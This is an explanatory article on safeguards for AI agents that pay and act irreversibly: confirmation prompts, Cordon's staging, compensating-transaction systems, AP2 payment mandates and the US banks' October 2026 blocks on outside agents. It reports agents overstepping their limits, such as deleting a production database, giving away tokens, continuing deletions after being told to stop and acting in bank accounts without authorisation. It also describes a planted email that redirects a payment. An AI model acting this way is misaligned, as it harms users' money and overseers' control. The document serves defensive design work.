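Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, five of them are commit points, and one of those five is a mistake. If the agent asks the user to confirm every action, and the user catches 17% of mistakes in the first half of the session and 5% in the second, the chance of catching the mistake is about 11%. If the agent asks only at commit points, and does so at 92% of them (its recall), the user's catch rate stays at 17% and the chance is 0.92 × 17%, or about 16%. Asking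 about every action would be better only if recall fell below about 65%. The calculation assumes that the number of questions causes the decline in the user's catch rate, although time spent at the screen may also contribute.

Asking users at commit points therefore makes better use of their attention, but those points have to be recognised first. When an agent orders through a dedicated payment tool, the tool's software can require approval every time, whether or not the model recognises the commit point. In a browser, the click that places an order looks much like any other click, so Operator had to rely on the model's judgement, while ClawBench needed a person to identify the committing request on each site in advance.

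Asking for confirmation only before a commit point is also different from asking only at the end of a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) had 48 people supervise an agent through tasks with several steps. They finished 13.54% faster with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. The study measured time and preference, not irreversible harm, but intermediate checks matter more when an agent makes a non-refundable purchase early in a task.

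A user who buys something every day may find even one question per purchase too many. Developers can reduce the number of questions by having the agent ask only about payments above a certain amount, or only when it deals with someone new. The table applies these rules to mistakes from earlier cases, assuming that software enforces the rules.

| Mistake | Ask at commit points | Ask above $100 | Ask for a new recipient |
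|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs for $31.43 from a shop with a saved card | Yes | No | Probably not |
| $3,200 for a $320 bill from a saved payee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lobstar Wilde's transfer of all its tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thank-you email to Rob Pike | Yes | No | Yes |
| The deletion of PocketOS's database | Yes | No | No |

An amount limit works only when the action has a price that software can read. It would not have stopped the deletion, and it could easily have missed the promise of 24,000 francs in a text message. Small payments also add up, and 30 orders of $90 would total $2,700 without requiring confirmation. A running total would fix this if the user had to confirm as soon as spending since the last approval passed $100.

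Asking about new recipients suits people who mostly buy from the same shops, because the questions become rarer over time. It works poorly for an agent like Lobstar Wilde, which routinely sent tokens to strangers, because its owner would have had to approve every gift. It also misses a payment to a familiar shop for ten times the usual amount. A system could compare each payment with earlier ones to the same recipient, which would flag the $3,200 but would require a history that a new user does not have.

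These rules work best together, with the agent asking the user about any new recipient, any unusual sum and any deletion the user cannot reverse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026), a survey, found that adapting the questions to the risk was the only approach claimed to combine little fatigue with high security, but found no product that used it. Anthropic's auto mode is similar, but a classifier makes most of the decisions that a person could have made.

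### What the user needs to see

Asking at the right time achieves little if the user can't judge the action from the question. The same survey found that most approval requests in products show only a raw command on a single line, and some just ask whether to allow the action. In the file-damage study, one such request was for the command "python3 setup.py". This routine-looking command runs whatever code the file contains, so a user who approves it without opening the file doesn't know what it will do.

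For a purchase, the user needs to see who will receive the money, the full price with fees, and what the agent is buying, with details such as shoe size. For a message, they need the complete text and every recipient. Before a bulk deletion, they should see the number of items and some examples. In one of OpenAI's illustrations, Operator says it has selected all the emails under a label and asks whether to delete them, without giving the number.

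The confirmation request should also show whether the user can undo the action, and until when. A person might reasonably approve a refundable hotel booking at a glance but want to check the dates of a non-refundable one. Any differences from the original instruction should appear at the top, because a user who asked for size 42 will spot size 24 more easily when the two numbers are side by side.

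These details should come from the request the agent is about to send, not from the agent's summary, since Operator got the total for the eggs wrong. ClawBench's blocking tool already captures the contents of an order before it reaches the shop, and a similar tool could show them to the user. If the price or recipient changes after the user approves, the agent should have to ask again.

For shell commands, a system can also show what the command would do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the user's system. An approver then compares the observed effects with the task, and Caper reverses the command if the approver rejects it. Compared with six other systems, Caper had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes on both benchmarks. Like other trial runs, this method works for files but not for a bank transfer.

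People seem to read more carefully when a request gives them something to judge. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must have other causes, since users can reject a good plan as a matter of taste and see far fewer plans than permission requests. Approving a plan is also different from approving its result, because the agent may depart from the plan or carry it out badly.

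Users need to be able to correct an action as well as reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple approval and an option that hands control to a person, who can change the details before the action goes ahead. With the second option, a user who notices an extra zero can change $3,200 to $320. If the user could only refuse, the agent would have to guess what was wrong.

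Developers can test whether any of this helps by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes. The software might occasionally show a user a request with the wrong payee or an extra zero, and block the payment if the user approves it. If the user misses the error, the system can suggest a break or hand the work to someone else. Anthropic's experiment used essentially the same method with paid testers, but real users would have to agree to it first, and every planted error takes up some of the attention it measures. Even so, a test of 100 such requests would give a developer a direct estimate of *c*, which OpenAI left out of its claim of a 90% reduction.

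## Holding back effects until a task is checked: Cordon and related systems

A confirmation step covers one action at a time, but some mistakes are visible only across several actions. Staging holds an agent's outward effects, such as payments and messages, in a queue until software has checked the whole task. Other systems release the effects immediately and try to reverse them if a later step fails. Both methods draw on database research, where programmers have long dealt with tasks that stop halfway.

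### A trip that fails halfway

In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. A transaction often locks the records it uses, so one that runs for hours keeps others waiting. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either all the shorter transactions succeed or compensating transactions make up for those already completed.

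Suppose a saga has three steps, *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃, and the first two have compensating actions *C*₁ and *C*₂. If *T*₃ fails, the system runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁.

It compensates in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other people can see the intermediate state and act on it before the compensation runs.

An agent booking a weekend in Lisbon might pay €240 for a flight and then find that the hotel has no rooms left. The compensating action is to cancel the flight. If the airline charges a €60 cancellation fee, the user gets €180 back, perhaps after several days, and loses the seat. If the agent then finds another hotel but the fare has risen to €310, the user pays €370 in total for the flight. Keeping the original ticket while looking for another hotel would have saved €130. If the ticket is non-refundable,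 there is no compensating action *C*₁ to run, and the user has paid for a flight without a hotel.

The order of the bookings affects the expected loss. If the flight booking succeeds 95% of the time and the hotel booking then fails 10% of the time, booking the flight first costs an average of €5.70 per trip in cancellation fees (0.95 × 0.10 × €60). If the hotel offers free cancellation, booking it first costs nothing in fees.

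### Who chooses the compensating action

In a conventional saga, a programmer decides the steps and their compensating actions in advance. This is difficult with an agent, which often chooses its next step only after seeing the result of the last one. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapted sagas to agents by pairing each operation with a compensating transaction. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), SagaLLM relies on a language model to plan the task, turn the plan into code, choose the compensating actions and find the details they need. The model could therefore choose the right action, such as cancelling a flight, but supply the wrong booking reference.

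RAC leaves less of this to the model. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the error looks temporary, then uses a language model to find an alternative. If neither works, a fixed program goes through the log in reverse and compensates for each completed step. A developer can specify that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight", or the tool's maker can include this in the tool's description. RAC uses a language model to choose the compensating action only if neither has specified one.

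Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent, with and without written advice on recovering from failures. They wrote three problems with failures that the instructions did not mention. Two involved scheduling jobs on machines that broke down. In the other, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

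| System | Temporary breakdown | Permanent breakdown | Third booking fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Ordinary agent with advice | 3 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| SagaLLM | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| RAC | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 0 |

RAC did best overall, but three runs per problem are too few to measure its reliability. No system completed the group booking with GPT-5.4, the more capable model. The comparison with SagaLLM is also weak evidence, because SagaLLM's published code failed to run and Perera and colleagues tested a version they had modified.

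The results also don't settle whether a language model should choose the compensating action, because RAC used a model for this too in most of the tests. On the two machine problems, both the standard version and one with hand-written pairs succeeded in every run. RAC and SagaLLM differed more in how they plan. SagaLLM plans the whole task in advance and makes a new plan when something unexpected happens. In an extra run without the usual limits, it made ten new plans and took about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped without finishing the task. With real bookings, each of those actions could have cost a cancellation fee.

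RAC has a more serious weakness with irreversible actions, because it treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless tools, such as one that prints text, have no opposite. But an email tool has no opposite either. If the agent has already emailed three travellers that their flights are booked, RAC could cancel the flights and leave the emails uncorrected. RAC also reverses every completed step for which it has a compensating action, even if the user would rather keep the flight and choose a hotel later.

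### How Cordon holds effects back

Compensation begins after the harm, or at least the payment. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that tries to catch the problem earlier. Published in June, Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and treats each task as one transaction with three phases:

- **Prepare.** The agent works as usual, but its file changes go into a shadow copy, which it can read and edit while the real files stay the same. Outward effects, such as messages and requests to other services, go into a queue called the outbox.
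- **Validate.** Cordon checks the file changes and the queued effects together, including which earlier results led to each of them.
- **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the approved effects. Otherwise it discards the shadow copy and cancels the queue.

In Cordon's main example, an agent investigates a service outage. It reads the service's logs, which contain a secret access key, summarises the errors and prepares a message to the engineers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each step looks harmless because it is a normal part of the job, but together the steps could send the key to everyone in the channel. A filter that searches the message for the key could miss it if the summary had encoded or reworded it. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can block the message unless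 the channel has permission to receive that information.

A payment can go wrong in the same way. An agent might read an email with new bank details for Miller Auto Repair, update the saved payee and then pay the bill. Each step is routine, but if a thief wrote the email, the thief gets the money. A rule that requires the user's approval only for new recipients could miss this, since the payee's name has not changed. Under Cordon's rules, untrusted input cannot justify a sensitive change unless the task's constraints allow it, so Cordon could stop the update if someone had marked payee details as sensitive.

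Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a task as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*<sub>t</sub>) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

Here *T* is the transaction, *E* its outward effects, and *W* and *D* the local data it has written and deleted. *C*<sub>t</sub> combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*. In words, Cordon can commit a task only if the whole task satisfies the current constraints, every outward effect is still in the queue, and Cordon can still restore the local data.

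The constraints apply at commitment, so a user can change their mind until then. If Summer Yue's agent had put its trash commands in such a queue, her order to stop could have cancelled them. But Cordon would have needed to receive the order as a change in her intent, not just as another message for the model to read.

Chen and colleagues list nine rules for the check, covering secrets, untrusted input, permissions, approvals, rollback and record-keeping. None requires a payment to match a bill. If the agent enters $3,200 for Miller's $320 invoice, the payment could pass because the payee and the action are allowed. But Cordon's record links the payment to the invoice, which Anthropic's auto-mode classifier would not receive, so a developer could add a rule that the two amounts must match.

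Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, use the model's own confidence to look for mistakes that no rule anticipates. A language model assigns a probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to each of the *n* pieces of text it writes, and they define its confidence as

exp((1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>).

Their system calculates this figure for important parts of an agent's code, with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may not be based on it, and the system can make the agent try again. With the Miller bill, this could catch an agent that was as confident in $3,200 without the invoice as with it. It would probably miss an agent that had misread the invoice, because the invoice would then increase the agent's confidence in the wrong amount. Sun and colleagues tested the method on data analysis, not payments.

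### What the 45 workflows tested

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows in areas such as programming, office work and customer support. Without protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Defences adapted from existing approaches, such as permission checks and output filters, stopped 14 of the effects before they were committed, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before they were committed.

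The researchers built the workflows themselves, although they drew on task patterns from existing benchmarks, and the rules Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation. The perfect score therefore mainly shows that Cordon detects the kinds of problem its designers had in mind. Even if the workflows were a random sample of risky tasks, 45 successes out of 45 would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%.

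The figure of 14 is a total across nine kinds of rival defence, each tested on only five workflows, one for each kind of risk. A company that used several of these defences together might stop more. The five risks, which don't include payments, are direct changes to sensitive files, changes to such files made through a command, two kinds of leak, and mass deletion.

The next table gives the costs for the same 45 workflows, including time spent waiting for approval.

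| Approval policy | Average time per task | Text processed (tokens) | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Approve everything | 31.35 s | 1.36 million | 45 |
| Reject risky actions | 23.64 s | 1.42 million | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | 1.45 million | 40 |

Approving everything made tasks 22.7% slower, while rejecting risky actions made them 7.5% faster. Chen and colleagues attribute the speedup mainly to Cordon ending dangerous runs early, which would not happen in a harmless task. Excluding waiting time, Cordon's work took up 22% to 23% of each run. If that share held for a harmless task, Cordon would make it roughly 30% longer.

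Cordon requests approval about once per task, far less often than a system that requires it for every action. But these tasks were all risky, and Chen and colleagues do not report how often Cordon interrupts harmless ones. Holding back an effect also doesn't prevent it if a person then approves it. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate users would refuse about six of the 45 requests. They might do better with Cordon, since it can show them where a message's contents came from.

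Cordon did not noticeably reduce the agent's ability to finish ordinary work. On a selection of customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 87.5% of the time without Cordon and 90% with it, a difference of one task if there were 40. On a selection of command-line tasks, every run succeeded with or without Cordon.

The evidence for restoring files is more convincing, because the researchers compared Cordon with tools that programmers already use. They scripted five failures and ran each three times. Cordon left no unwanted changes, and the agent could continue in all 15 runs. Two common ways of restoring files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could never continue. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 runs but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions.

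This protection works only if the agent's actions pass through Cordon and each tool declares what it reads, changes and sends. In a browser, the click that places an order is like any other click, so Cordon would need something like ClawBench's blocking tool to stage a purchase.

### Payments that go out twice

A lost reply can lead to a duplicate payment, and neither a queue nor a compensation log prevents this by itself. If the system crashes after releasing a payment but before the bank replies, it restarts with no record of whether the payment went through. RAC first responds to a temporary error by retrying, which risks paying twice.

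An idempotency key lets a payment company recognise a repeated request, but after a crash this works only if the software still has the key. The software should create the key and save it with the queued payment before the first attempt, as Cordon does in its outbox. Ding and colleagues describe a related danger, in which restoring an earlier state also restores a permission the agent has already used. A user's approval of one payment could then authorise a second.

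The choice of identifier also matters. If the software derives it from the payee and the amount, the payment company may mistake a second legitimate payment of $320 for a repeat. A random identifier avoids this but doesn't help if the agent adds the same bill to the queue twice, since each entry gets its own. An identifier based on the invoice number handles both cases, provided the bill has one. Payment companies also delete old identifiers, some after only a day, so a retry the following week may count as a new payment.

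Many services, including most web forms and email systems, accept no such identifier, so the software has to find out what happened before it tries again, for example by looking for the payment in the account's history. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system that records each intended request before sending it and marks the outcome as unknown if it crashes before receiving a definite result. After a restart, it can check with the service if the service allows it, but it does not simply resend the request. Cordon likewise doesn't resend an effect without evidence that the first attempt failed.

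This caution makes sense for payments, because a user can usually still pay a late bill but may not recover a duplicate payment. It makes less sense for an urgent warning, because sending it twice is better than not sending it. A developer therefore has to choose a policy for each kind of action.

People can create duplicates too. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, a blog post for programmers, points out that a user whose trip booking partly fails might start again and book everything twice. An identifier on the first attempt would not prevent this if the new attempt gets a different one. The agent could reduce the risk by telling the user exactly which bookings exist, not only that the trip failed.

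### When an action cannot wait

Staging works poorly when the agent needs the result of an outward action before it can continue. Suppose it has to book a flight and then an airport transfer, and the transfer company asks for the airline's booking number. That number does not exist while the flight booking is still in the queue. The agent could put a placeholder in a draft email and let the software fill it in later, but a transfer company that checks the number with the airline would reject one.

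The agent therefore has to commit the flight early. Cordon requires every outward effect to be in the queue when a transaction commits, so a developer would have to end one transaction with the flight and start another for the transfer. Cordon would then check the flight without information about whether a transfer was available. If every step depended on the previous step's result, each transaction would contain a single action, and staging would offer little more than approving actions one by one.

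*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise. The system holds back effects that can wait, but lets reversible outside actions happen early and compensates for them where possible if the task fails. Irreversible actions must wait until the whole task commits. The system could book a refundable flight early and get the booking number, but it would block a non-refundable booking until the commit. This protection works only if someone has classified the action correctly, and in Waghmare and Sufi's review only about half of the ratings matched the draft labels.

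Atomix also handles several agents working at once. If two agents each plan to spend €300 from a shared budget of €500, each purchase may pass its own check even though together they exceed the limit. Atomix commits a task only when no earlier conflicting work can still arrive.

A temporary reservation can make it much cheaper to commit early. When a customer books directly with an airline at least a week before departure, US rules require the airline, for 24 hours, to either hold the fare without payment or allow free cancellation. An agent could get a real booking number this way, arrange the transfer, and give up the flight if the transfer failed. The software would have to track the deadline, because after it the reservation could lapse or become an ordinary ticket with a cancellation fee.

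In the Lobstar Wilde case, only the token purchase had to happen before a check. The agent had to buy the tokens before it could know how many to give away, and it could have resold them at a small loss. The transfer to the stranger was the last step, so it could have waited for a check. A rule comparing the 52 million tokens in the transfer with the $300 purchase would have exposed the mistake.

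Conversations are harder to stage. Sebastian Heyneman's agent had to send messages to get replies, so a system that held them all until the end would have prevented any negotiation. The system could have held only the message accepting the sponsorship, but it would first have had to identify that message as an acceptance. Staging would probably not have stopped the email to Rob Pike, since the organisers' instructions at the time did not forbid writing to strangers.

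Requests for web pages cannot wait either, because the agent needs each page to continue. If an address might contain private data, the software has to check it before the page loads, based only on the part of the task completed so far.

Holding back a purchase has risks, because a concert ticket may sell out while the agent finishes the rest of the task. A fare may also rise after the check, so the software should recheck the price just before it releases the order.

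Cordon cannot roll back an effect once it has left the queue. It keeps a record for later investigation or compensation, which could help with a refund or a card chargeback but cannot retrieve a sent email. Zhang does not claim to roll back irreversible outside effects either, and Sun and colleagues promise reversal or compensation only for recoverable effects.

Even rollback within an agent's own system is uncommon. Of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 27 have a rollback mechanism and 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The share with rollback was zero before 2025 and 9.5% in 2026. The rollback count is approximate because two reviewers separately labelled a sample and agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The survey covers agents that keep information between tasks, so it does not measure how common rollback is in shopping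 or payment products.

The 27 works cover three abilities: restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for a partly completed task, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues do not count these separately, but they say the last is rarer than the total suggests.

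## Limits set outside the agent: payment mandates and the banks' blocks of October 2026

Cordon and RAC run on the user's side, so they protect only the payments that pass through them. A payment network or a bank can refuse a payment whatever software the agent uses, but it needs a record of what the user allowed to tell which payments to refuse. Google and the card networks are developing such records. Banks had no such record for agents that logged in with a customer's password, and in October 2026 several large American banks restricted these agents or made customers responsible for them.

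### Two mandates, open and closed

A mandate is a signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy, and within what limits. Google announced a standard format for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol or AP2, in September 2025. More than 60 firms, including American Express and Mastercard, supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version had three mandates, for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment, but the current one, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. Google has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, so that it does not depend on any one platform, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

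The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the company that supplies the payment credential (such as a digital wallet), the merchant's payment processor, and sometimes the card network. This split lets the wallet company check the price without learning what the user bought.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate authorises one purchase at a final price.

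| Mandate | What it fixes | Signed by, if the user is present | Signed by, if the user is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable merchants, products and quantities | Not needed | User |
| Closed checkout | The merchant's final offer | User | Agent |
| Open payment | Limits on amount, payee, payment method and date | Not needed | User |
| Closed payment | Exact amount, payee and payment method | User | Agent |

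The user signs on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, such as a page in a wallet app. The page must run on ordinary software, without a language model. It shows the terms and asks for a fingerprint or similar proof before it uses the signing key. In a simpler arrangement, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user approves. The company must keep that key out of the agent's reach, or the agent could approve its own purchases.

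### A purchase with the user present and absent

When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs a final offer. The agent drafts the closed checkout and payment mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves and signs them. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet company, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase. The agent then passes the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with its own offer and starts the payment, and the processor checks that the payment belongs to that offer. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

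A hash links the two mandates. It is a short code computed from the merchant's offer, and it changes if anyone alters the offer. The closed payment mandate contains this code, so a thief who copied the mandate could not use it to pay for a different cart. In UCP, a related standard for online checkouts, the checkout mandate must also include the merchant's signature, which makes it hard for either side to claim later that the price was different.

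When the user will be absent, they sign the two open mandates in advance. These name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent later finds an offer, it signs the closed mandates and presents them with the open ones. The merchant checks the products against the user's limits, and the wallet company checks the amount and the payee. If either finds a limit that its software cannot interpret, it must reject the purchase, but it can invite the user to come back and approve it directly.

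When the user is present, this is a confirmation step that happens whether or not the agent decides to ask, so the agent's confirmation recall no longer matters. How carefully the user reads still matters, as it does with the open mandates, because the agent drafts those too. An agent that has misread size 42 as size 24 will write size 24 into the mandate, and if the user signs without noticing, every later check will confirm the wrong size.

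### What a $200 limit stops

The example in AP2's documentation is the purchase of a pair of gold limited-edition trainers, women's size 9, from a single named shop. The user sets a limit of $200, and the mandates expire after an hour. The shop offers the shoes for $199, so the purchase goes through. The table shows what would happen to some possible mistakes under the same mandates.

| Mistake | Stopped? | Reason |
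|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts a price of $240 | Yes | The amount is above the limit |
| The agent buys from a different shop | Yes | The shop is not on the list |
| The agent orders two pairs at $95 each | Yes | The mandate allows one pair |
| The agent orders size 8 | Yes | The product code includes the size, and only size 9 is listed |
| The agent pays $199 when another shop charges $120 | No | The price is within the limit |
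| The user signed a mandate for the wrong size | No | The order matches the mandate |
| The shop does not accept returns | No | No standard limit covers returns |

How well a mandate protects against a wrong purchase depends on how narrowly the user has defined the right product. AP2 matches products by their codes, and a mandate can list several acceptable ones. If the list includes a red and a blue pair of shoes, the agent may buy either. A request for "comfortable running shoes" has no product code, so the agent has to choose the codes itself or leave out the product limit. Without that limit, the mandate would allow anything the shop sells for up to $200. A merchant that considers a request too vague can require the user to come back and confirm.

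The last row matters most for irreversible actions. AP2's standard limits cover money, merchants, products, payment methods and dates, but none requires that the user be able to cancel or return the purchase. The shop's offer in the example states a 30-day return policy, so the information is available. AP2 also lets developers define new limits, and an obvious one would allow only refundable purchases. Merchants that didn't yet support this limit would have to reject mandates containing it.

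The merchant checks whether the products match the mandate, although it profits from the sale. The wallet company cannot check this because it doesn't receive the list of products. A dishonest or careless merchant could therefore accept an order outside the user's limits. This would be risky for the merchant, since the user could produce the signed mandate in a dispute. But AP2 leaves disputes to the payment networks, so a mandate is evidence about who made the mistake and does not itself entitle anyone to a refund.

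AP2's designers assume that attackers will sometimes manipulate agents, and they rely on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. This works only if the agent can use an open mandate only once. Ordinary software attached to the agent is mainly responsible for preventing a second use. Wallet companies, networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. If the agent's software failed and nobody else checked, two purchases under the $200 mandate would cost up to $400.

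The documentation is also inconsistent about units, which could defeat a limit. It defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents, but one example writes $100.50 as 100.50. The limit on total spending has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. A developer who meant $1,000 and entered 100000, in cents, would authorise $100,000 if the wallet company's software read the number as dollars.

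For the $320 repair bill, an open mandate for up to $350 payable only to Miller Auto Repair would block both a mistaken payment of $3,200 and a payment to Miller Auto Parts. But the current version of AP2 is built mainly for cards, and support for bank transfers is planned but not yet available. Its sample programs use simulated payment companies, so they demonstrate the checks but don't show how often real mandates prevent mistakes.

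### What Visa and Mastercard require

According to Mondaq, Visa's rules require the company that runs the agent to register with Visa, verify that an instruction came from the user, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. The rules let the company decide how to do most of this, whereas AP2 specifies what each signed record must contain.

Mastercard's Agent Pay programme, launched in 2025, also works with registered agents and replaces the card number with a token linked to the agent. Mastercard's closest counterpart to AP2 is Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and which is compatible with AP2. The FIDO Alliance describes Verifiable Intent as a framework that lets users authorise and control an agent's actions. A company could therefore also use AP2-style mandates to meet part of Visa's requirements, although Mondaq does not say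 whether Visa would accept them as sufficient.

Neither network's approach settles who pays when an agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong thing. Mondaq notes that following the rules will probably protect a company from network fines but not from a customer's claim that its agent exceeded the authority the customer gave it. The protection American Express has announced would go further by reimbursing the cardholder.

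The networks are also working on common standards. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO Alliance group that is writing specifications for payments by agents, starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has published a framework for sending a user's intent along with a card payment. It asked for comments by 30 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, and may develop a full specification later.

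Payment networks that share a way to identify agents could still differ in which agents they accept. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* reports that the two networks and Ant International, a payments company, are working on common identification, but each network will keep its own checks and decisions.

### Separate accounts and what a cap is worth

A simpler limit is to give the agent an account that holds only money the user can afford to lose. Finder's review of five trading platforms, carried by Boston 25 News, describes how far each separates the agent's money from the user's other funds.

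| Platform | Separation of the agent's money | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Dedicated account that the customer funds separately | Notification of each trade, and a way to disconnect the agent at any time |
| Coinbase for Agents | Isolated sub-account | Limits on total capital, types of asset and size of trade |
| Public | None described | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
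| SoFi (Composer) | None described | Customer sets the trading rules and can test them on past data |
| Webull | None described; the agent connects to the main account | Customer must verify orders and monitor positions |

Robinhood's notifications arrive after the trade and do not undo it, but they help prevent further mistakes. Its support staff can also compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, which could help explain a mistake.

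The arithmetic shows why an account limit and a payment limit work best together. Let *A* be the money the agent can reach, *c* the most it can send in one payment, and *n* the number of payments it can make before someone stops it. If nobody can reverse the payments, the largest possible loss is

min(*A*, *n* × *c*).

Suppose the cap is $200 per payment, the agent can make ten payments a day, and the user checks the account once a week. The agent could then lose 70 × $200, or $14,000, without exceeding the cap. If the account holds only $500, the agent can lose no more than $500. AP2's limit on total spending also limits the total loss under a mandate that the agent can use repeatedly, provided the wallet company keeps a correct running total.

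If the user can recover a share *r* of the money, the largest loss falls to

(1 − *r*) × min(*A*, *n* × *c*).

If the agent pays by card at a shop that refunds 90% of the price, the $500 limit caps the loss at $50. With a blockchain transfer to a stranger, *r* is usually zero, so the user can lose all $500. To keep the same worst case as on a card, the user needs a much lower cap for payments that are final.

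A cap does not make small mistakes rarer. An agent that makes ten payments of $50 a week and sends one in 100 to the wrong recipient will lose $5 a week on average, or $260 a year, even though every payment is well below a $200 cap. A cap close to the expected price also limits overpayment more tightly than misdirected payments. With a cap of $350 on the $320 bill, the agent can overpay the right shop by at most $30, but it can send the wrong recipient the full $350.

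The agent may also have access to more money than the user put into the account. Lobstar Wilde's owner put in $50,000, but the agent gave away about $250,000 in tokens that strangers had sent it. An owner can guard against this by regularly moving any surplus out of the account. Losses can also exceed the balance when an agent trades with borrowed money, so a capped account should not allow such trading.

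### How the banks responded

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can carry out tasks. Some people gave such assistants their bank passwords. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on an earnings call that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

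The next day, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that his bank was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits. The Paypers (2026) reports that the limits will last while the bank works out who is liable for payments an agent authorises. Moynihan also wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account.

On 16 October Citi said it did not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. The same day Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said his firm was blocking agents, including Muse. The National Law Review (2026) reports 10 to 20 attempts a week, while PYMNTS reports dozens.

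Wells Fargo instead chose to let customers use agents at their own risk. Its new terms for online access, published by 20 October and due to take effect on 24 November, treat every transaction by an agent as authorised by the customer. The bank accepts no duty to monitor agents but can cut off their access at any time.

On 22 October the news site Axios reported that large banks were detecting agents inside customers' accounts. Its reporter told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases customers had shared their passwords. In others, agents appeared to have acted without the customer's authorisation, such as by calling the bank with a complaint. Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents, although it said it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms.

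Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed case of a customer losing money through the activity that Axios and Reuters described. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* describes a risk but gives no proof of widespread unauthorised transfers. This lack of evidence does not show that agents handle bank accounts safely, since few customers seem to use them this way so far and some may not have noticed an error.

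In November more banks changed their terms. Citi made customers responsible for what outside agents do in their accounts, and Citizens and PNC made similar changes, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citi also bans outside agents from logging in, but some will probably get past the ban, and the new terms cover those cases. JPMorgan's new terms, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own.

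Five firms were involved by mid-October. JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Schwab restricted agents, while Wells Fargo relied on its contract. News reports give different counts, partly because they mix blocks with contract changes. PYMNTS counts the four firms that restrict agents. The National Law Review also counts four firms, but it includes Wells Fargo and leaves out Bank of America. It then writes that four firms chose a block and Wells Fargo did not, which would make five. The table adds the firms that followed.

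| Firm | Restricts outside agents | Contract holds the customer responsible |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced 13 October | From 1 January 2027 |
| Bank of America | Announced 14 October | Yes, according to TechRadar |
| Charles Schwab | Announced 16 October | Not reported |
| Citi | Announced 16 October | Since November |
| Wells Fargo | No general block | From 24 November |
| Morgan Stanley | Reported 22 October | Not reported |
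| Citizens and PNC | Not reported | Since November |

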